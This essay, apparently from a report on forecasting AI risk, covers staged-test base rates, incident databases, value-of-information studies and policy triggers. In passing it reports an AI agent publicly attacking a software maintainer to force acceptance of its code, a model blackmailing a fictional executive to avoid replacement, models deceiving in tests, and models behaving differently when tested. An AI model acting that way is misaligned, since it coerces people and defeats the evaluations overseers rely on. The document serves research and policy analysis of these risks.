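Suppose companies run 100 million agent sessions a day, one in ten million resembles the scenario in a staged test, and the model misbehaves in 90% of those. That would produce nine incidents a day. If only one session in ten billion resembles the scenario, there would be an incident roughly every four months. Staged tests estimate only how often the model misbehaves once it is in the scenario. People who argue about whether a rate of 96% is alarming often disagree about how common the scenario is, which companies could estimate from their logs.

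In 2025 Anthropic knew of no such behavior in real use. Lynch and colleagues now describe a case that comes close. After a volunteer who maintains a software library rejected an AI agent's code, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into accepting it. One case isn't enough to estimate how often this happens, but it weakens the objection that such things happen only in invented scenarios.

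### Counting incidents

Cases like this end up in public collections such as the AI Incident Database, which accepts submissions from anyone and relies heavily on news reports. The OECD runs a monitor that also draws on the news. Both therefore record mainly what journalists chose to report. The volunteer's case became known because the attack was public and he could tell that an AI agent was behind it. Someone who is denied a loan because of a faulty model may never find out why, and a company that knows has little reason to disclose it.

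Incident reports also arrive late. Suppose a database has usually recorded 40% of a quarter's incidents by the time the quarter ends, and 90% a year later. If it lists 60 incidents for the quarter that just ended and 108 for the same quarter a year earlier, incidents seem to have fallen by almost half. Dividing each count by the share usually recorded gives estimates of 150 for the latest quarter and 120 for the earlier one, a rise of 25%. People who chart incidents without this correction will keep seeing an apparent recent decline.

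Even a real rise in incidents can have several causes, including greater use of AI. If the number of incidents grew by 25% while people used AI twice as much, the rate per use fell by more than a third. Someone predicting total harm needs the number of incidents, while someone predicting whether AI systems will become more reliable needs the rate. Hardly anyone has good data on use, so forecasters usually have to guess the rate.

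Greater attention can raise the number of reported AI incidents even if incidents are no more common. After one widely read story about a chatbot, reporters look for similar cases, and victims who had kept quiet come forward. A law requiring companies to report incidents would also quickly raise the count. A rough check is to count separately the events that the press would have covered anyway, such as deaths. If these rise as fast as minor incidents, growing attention is a less likely explanation for the increase.

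Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, links to Epoch AI data on whether AI's growing hacking skill is affecting people's lives, with link text describing cyber incidents as flat since Fable 5. This is decent evidence against predictions of a wave of attacks within weeks of such a model's release. It is weaker evidence about the next few years, because criminals need time to adopt new tools, victims often discover a break-in months later, and defenders have been using the same models to find and fix weaknesses.

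## Early events that would change a long-run forecast

People can usually explain a surprising test result or accident in a way that fits what they already believed. This is harder if they have said beforehand how the event would change their estimate, as Parry and colleagues had forecasters do for a future laboratory trial. Such answers also show which early events are worth watching for.

### Measuring evidence before it arrives

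A person's current estimate must equal the average of their possible later estimates, weighted by the probability of each. Suppose someone puts a long-run risk at 10% and sees a 20% chance of an early event, such as a serious AI accident before 2030. If they would raise their estimate to 30% if the event happens and lower it to 5% if it doesn't, their estimates are consistent, because 20% × 30% + 80% × 5% = 6% + 4% = 10%.

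This person's forecast has a 20% chance of rising by 20 points and an 80% chance of falling by 5. These cancel out on average, so they can't expect to end up more or less worried, but they can expect the forecast to move by an average of 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5 = 8 points in either direction.

Even a terrible event has no value as evidence if it would not change the forecast. In an example from the Forecasting Research Institute, Eve puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 3% and sees a 15% chance that a cyberattack will kill or injure at least 100 people before 2030. Eve's estimate of catastrophe risk would be 3% with or without the attack, so the expected shift is zero.

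Counting points works badly for small risks. Someone who starts at 0.1% can't go down by more than 0.1 points, so even very reassuring news would hardly register. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, a study for the institute, therefore use a measure from information theory. For a long-run outcome U and an early event C, the value of information is

P(C) × D(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U if not C), P(U))

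D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a new probability q is from an old one p:

D(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

In the example, D is 0.154 if the event happens and 0.017 if it doesn't. Weighting these by 20% and 80% gives 0.044. For a 10% risk, the maximum is 0.325, the value of learning whether the outcome itself will happen, so the early event's value is about 14% of the maximum. This percentage allows comparisons between people who start from very different risk estimates.

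### The conditional trees study

McCaslin and colleagues asked whether experts could come up with better questions than those people already forecast. They interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and related risks, for about an hour each. Each person estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change that estimate a lot. A conditional tree is a diagram of such events, with a new estimate of the final outcome at the end of each branch.

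The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with exact resolution rules. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, then about 20 minutes on each one in a shortlist. They also rated popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions resolving by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap). The table lists the six questions the superforecasters found most informative, including two with deadlines after 2030.

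| Event | Deadline | Estimated chance | Share of maximum value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the world does little to prevent a repeat | 2050 | 6% | 6.3% |
| AI systems shut many people out of bank accounts, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 2030 | 16% | 3.6% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 33% | 1.7% |
| Developers try to shut down an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 2050 | 38% | 1.6% |
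| A panel of biologists judges that cheap extinction-level pathogens are feasible | 2030 | 39% | 1.4% |
| Developers or experts conclude that a leading company's AI system was deceptive | 2030 | 32% | 1.0% |

The best popular question, on whether OpenAI will announce that it has solved the main problems of keeping superintelligence under control, scored 0.28% of the maximum. Even with a ninefold advantage, the new questions for 2030 averaged only 1.2%, so the answer to a typical one would only slightly reduce these forecasters' uncertainty about extinction.

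The sample was also only eight people, so a single answer could decide a question's rank. One superforecaster saw only a 0.5% chance that AI would shut people out of things like bank accounts and voting, but would have raised the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it did. This event accounted for half of that person's estimated extinction risk, which made the question worth 25% of the maximum to them, compared with an average of about 0.5% for the other seven. None of the differences between individual questions on the shortlist was statistically significant, so their order in the table means little.

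The comparison with popular questions was somewhat lopsided too. McCaslin and colleagues chose most of the shortlist for its high scores in the quick first round, but chose the platform questions mainly for their popularity. As a check, they also added two randomly chosen low-scoring questions. One of these, about AI systems buying goods on their own, was worth only 0.02%, less than most of the popular questions. Much of the advantage may therefore come from screening, which the platforms could do without interviewing experts.

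Conditional forecasts are hard to make. A forecaster who puts the risk at 10% and the chance of an event at 20% can't consistently say that the event would raise the risk to 60%, because 20% × 60% is 12%, which is more than the total risk. The forecasters often made this mistake at first, and the survey software asked them to correct it. Their starting estimates were also unstable. The group's average estimate of extinction risk rose from 0.25% in July 2023 to 0.94% in a follow-up early the next year, mostly because two people had roughly quadrupled their estimates. That is a larger relative change than the group expected from four of the six events in the table.

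### What has happened to the questions since

The answer to the question about deception is probably already yes, but only because the full rule is broader than the study's short summary. The summary describes a costly incident, after which developers or experts conclude that the system was deceptive. The full rule also counts a public report by a top AI company that one of its own leading models behaved deceptively. AI companies now regularly publish tests in which their models mislead people, and the rule doesn't exclude staged tests.

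The superforecasters expected to roughly triple their estimates of extinction risk if this happened. If they were picturing a real accident, a staged test would give them little reason to raise their estimates that much. The study measured the value of the event they had in mind, which may not be the event that satisfies the rule.

The answer to the revenue question is on course to be yes. That requires revenue from deep learning, the technique behind nearly all current AI, to double over every two-year period from 2023 to 2030. The combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew almost fivefold in 2025, but the answer would be no if deep learning revenue failed to double over any one of those periods.

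Claude Opus 4 arguably met one of the power-seeking question's two conditions when it blackmailed a fictional executive in Anthropic's tests, because the question's list of behaviors includes trying to manipulate people. The other condition is that the developers try to disable or destroy the system because of such behavior, but Anthropic responded partly by retraining its models.

AI has not killed a million people. There is no publicly known case of AI shutting people out on the scale the rule requires, such as keeping 5% of a country's voters from a national election. The pathogen question can't resolve until someone assembles the panel of biologists and asks them.

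McCaslin and colleagues also surveyed 11 experts who were worried about AI. The most useful question for these experts, at about 15% of the maximum value, had a much later date. It was whether the world will still have no aligned AGI in 2070 (aligned means, roughly, that the system reliably does what people want). The rule for resolving the question defines AGI partly by an average score of 90% on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions. This test of general ability is already out of date, since GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, according to Sarma and colleagues, and hardly anyone would call GPT-4 an AGI. The question can still be useful because the rule also requires programming skill and evidence of alignment.

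### Two groups that barely moved

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether people who disagree about AI risk could name early events that would settle the argument. It used an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together on the question that divides them. The project was a follow-up to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where months of argument had changed few minds.

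Eleven participants were concerned about AI and eleven were sceptical. The concerned participants were all domain experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

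The concerned group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said they changed their estimates for reasons other than the project's arguments. Each group could summarise the other's arguments accurately, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap very well.

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. One of the best that will resolve by 2030 was whether METR or a similar organisation will find that AI has dangerous abilities such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues estimate in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the answer should close 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between the median pair of opponents.

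For at least half of each group, some question was at least 5% to 10% as informative as learning for certain whether the catastrophe would happen. These questions mostly differed between the groups. The concerned group cared most about whether alignment research succeeds, and the sceptics cared most about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power. Economic effects and most advances in capability, which get much of the public attention, would do little to change either group's forecasts.

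Scientists in other fields don't always end up agreeing either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of researchers who had taken part in adversarial collaborations, about 34% reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

### Why the same evidence may not bring agreement

Bayes' rule helps to explain why a single event would do so little to close the gap between the two groups. The concerned group's 20% risk means odds of 1:4, and the sceptics' 0.12% means odds of about 1:832, so the concerned group's odds are about 208 times as high. Evidence multiplies a person's odds by its likelihood ratio. If both groups always agreed on that ratio, the concerned group's odds would stay about 208 times as high as the sceptics'.

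| Evidence that both groups accept | Sceptics | Concerned group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12% | 20% | 20 points |
| Ten times as likely if catastrophe is coming | 1.2% | 71% | 70 points |
| Ten times as likely if it isn't | 0.01% | 2.4% | 2.4 points |

Alarming news would at first widen the gap between the groups in percentage points, while reassuring news would narrow it. Raising the sceptics to 20% would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 208, which would also raise the concerned group to 98%. In practice the groups also disagree about likelihood ratios, so the gap can shrink faster or slower than this.

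Similarly, the superforecasters in the conditional trees study would multiply their estimate of extinction risk by 10.7, to about 10%, if four of the most alarming events in the table all happened. That is still below the average of 17% that the study's worried experts started from.

The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people can't disagree if they have the same prior beliefs and their current beliefs are common knowledge. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes this result and adds that the assumption of identical priors is doubtful in practice. It looks doubtful here too, since the sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to large mammals on most continents when a more intelligent species arrived. No event before 2030 can show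 which of these reference classes is the right one.

People can still argue about priors. The concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, and one reader of the institute's summary objected that long arguments about the future are usually wrong. The reader thought that if smart people with good forecasting records remain unconvinced by such an argument, it is probably not good enough. Superforecasters' resistance is some evidence against the argument, but less than the reader suggests, because their record is worse on AI than on subjects like elections, where the objection would be strong.

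Another reader thought the difference in style might come from the positions themselves. Sceptics can point out that nothing like this has ever happened, but anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain how it would happen. If so, the concerned group's preference for theory is weak evidence of how they reason on other subjects.

The groups were much closer on questions about the longer term. Both thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 (the medians were 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group). Over the next thousand years, the sceptics put a 30% chance on AI causing extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the concerned group put it at 40%. Part of this agreement comes from the broader list of bad outcomes. The rest comes from the longer period, because the sceptics expect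 AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future much later than the concerned group does (the median dates were 2450 and 2045).

Many of the sceptics found their own estimates worryingly high, so it would be wrong to describe them as people who think AI is safe. But the difference of 405 years matters a great deal to a government, because if the sceptics are right, there is plenty of time to wait for better evidence.

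### The evidence dilemma

Governments have to decide what to do before the two sides agree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and a large group of independent experts, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. Governments may lock in measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

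How bad the dilemma is depends on what a precaution costs and how long it stays useful. In the first example, the risk of disaster is 10%. Suppose the disaster would do 100 units of damage and a precaution would halve its probability. The precaution would prevent 5 units of damage on average. That figure rises to 15 if the early event happens and the risk goes up to 30%, and falls to 2.5 if the event doesn't happen and the risk drops to 5%.

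A precaution that costs 2 units is worth taking now because it saves more than it costs whether or not the event happens. One that costs 8 is worth taking only if the event happens, so it makes sense to wait. But if waiting makes the 8-unit precaution half as effective, it would save only 7.5 units after the event, and the government would never have a good reason to adopt it. The early event changes the risk estimate by the same amount in every case, but the government gains from waiting for it only if the precaution is expensive and will still be effective enough later. The Forecasting Research Institute's measure leaves out costs and deadlines, so a question can score well and still be useless for a decision.

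The worried experts' answers show how this could happen with AI. For them, questions resolving by 2030 were worth on average only 0.6% of the maximum, compared with 5.9% for questions resolving between 2050 and 2070. But in the adversarial collaboration, the concerned group's median forecast for when AI would displace humans was 2045, so if people with these views are right, much of the best evidence will arrive too late to use.

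There is also a good case for demanding firmer evidence first. Sarma and colleagues point out that badly designed rules can favor large companies over start-ups, discourage open research and hold back AI tools that defenders need. These harms are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions people never pursued. And if a small chance of catastrophe justifies any precaution, there is no limit to what a government could spend on precautions.

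This argument is strongest against measures that are expensive and hard to reverse, and weak against cheap ones. Sarma and colleagues recommend starting with measures that are useful whether advanced AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, such as hiring technical experts and building the capacity to test AI systems. These measures also produce the evidence sooner.

### Triggers fixed in advance

For decisions that depend on timing, Sarma and colleagues propose naming the observations that should make a government reconsider its plans. For example, they say planners should revise any assumption that advanced AI is a long way off if AI systems can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, or if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research.

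Different policies need different triggers. Sarma and colleagues want security measures to respond to what AI can do, before companies release it, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists. Help for workers can wait for visible effects on jobs and wages, but governments should prepare retraining and better unemployment insurance in advance because these take years to set up.

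Triggers have to be more exact than these examples. By METR's measure, leading models can already finish tasks that take a person about a working week, though only half the time. At the latest rate of progress, they would reach two weeks within about four months. Naam estimated about 12 minutes for real work inside OpenAI. Two working weeks is 400 times as long, so even at the same rate, reaching it would take more than two and a half years. So a government that adopted the software trigger without naming a test and a success rate could argue for years about whether AI had met it.

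A trigger based on a test also fails if the test fails. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* mentions that models can change their behavior to suit the context, which makes testing harder. A model that behaves well only during tests would never activate the trigger.

Sarma and colleagues don't want triggers to work as automatic "trip wires". Thresholds are hard to choose in advance, people disagree about what it means when AI reaches them, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. This position is reasonable, but a government that promises only to reconsider its policy can keep that promise without changing anything.

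### Moving a trigger after AI reaches it

AI systems have already passed professional exams and mastered benchmarks whose designers expected them to stay hard for years. Sarma and colleagues note that no single milestone of this kind dramatically changed policy. Similarly, forecasters seem to have been more alarmed by the prospect of AI matching top virologists on a written test than they were after it happened.

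People who lower the importance of a milestone after AI reaches it aren't necessarily being dishonest. They may have learned that the test was easier than it looked, or that a high score doesn't make an AI useful in practice. For example, passing an exam once seemed to require most of a professional's abilities, but it turned out not to. In such cases, holding everyone to the original trigger would mean acting on evidence they now know is weak.

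Forecasters can always excuse a failed forecast by citing new information. The excuse is more convincing if they can name the information and show that it would have changed their mind before the result was known. The same applies to people who warn that a model will be dangerous and, when it proves harmless, move the warning to the next one.

People can also use triggers to put off a conclusion they should already have reached. For example, an official might put a risk at 10%, say that it will be 30% once AI can do some task, and be 95% sure that AI will do the task within a year. These numbers are inconsistent, because 95% × 30% is 28.5%, so the official's estimate should already be at least that high. People who are nearly certain that AI will reach a trigger should already have made most of the planned change to their estimate.

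An organisation can make triggers harder to change later by writing down the exact test, the estimate it expects to hold after each result, and what it would do in response. Someone outside the organisation should then judge whether AI has met the trigger. McCaslin and colleagues suggest a similar check on their own forecasters. Once the 2030 questions resolve, researchers could ask the same people for new estimates of extinction risk and compare these with the estimates they had said they would give.
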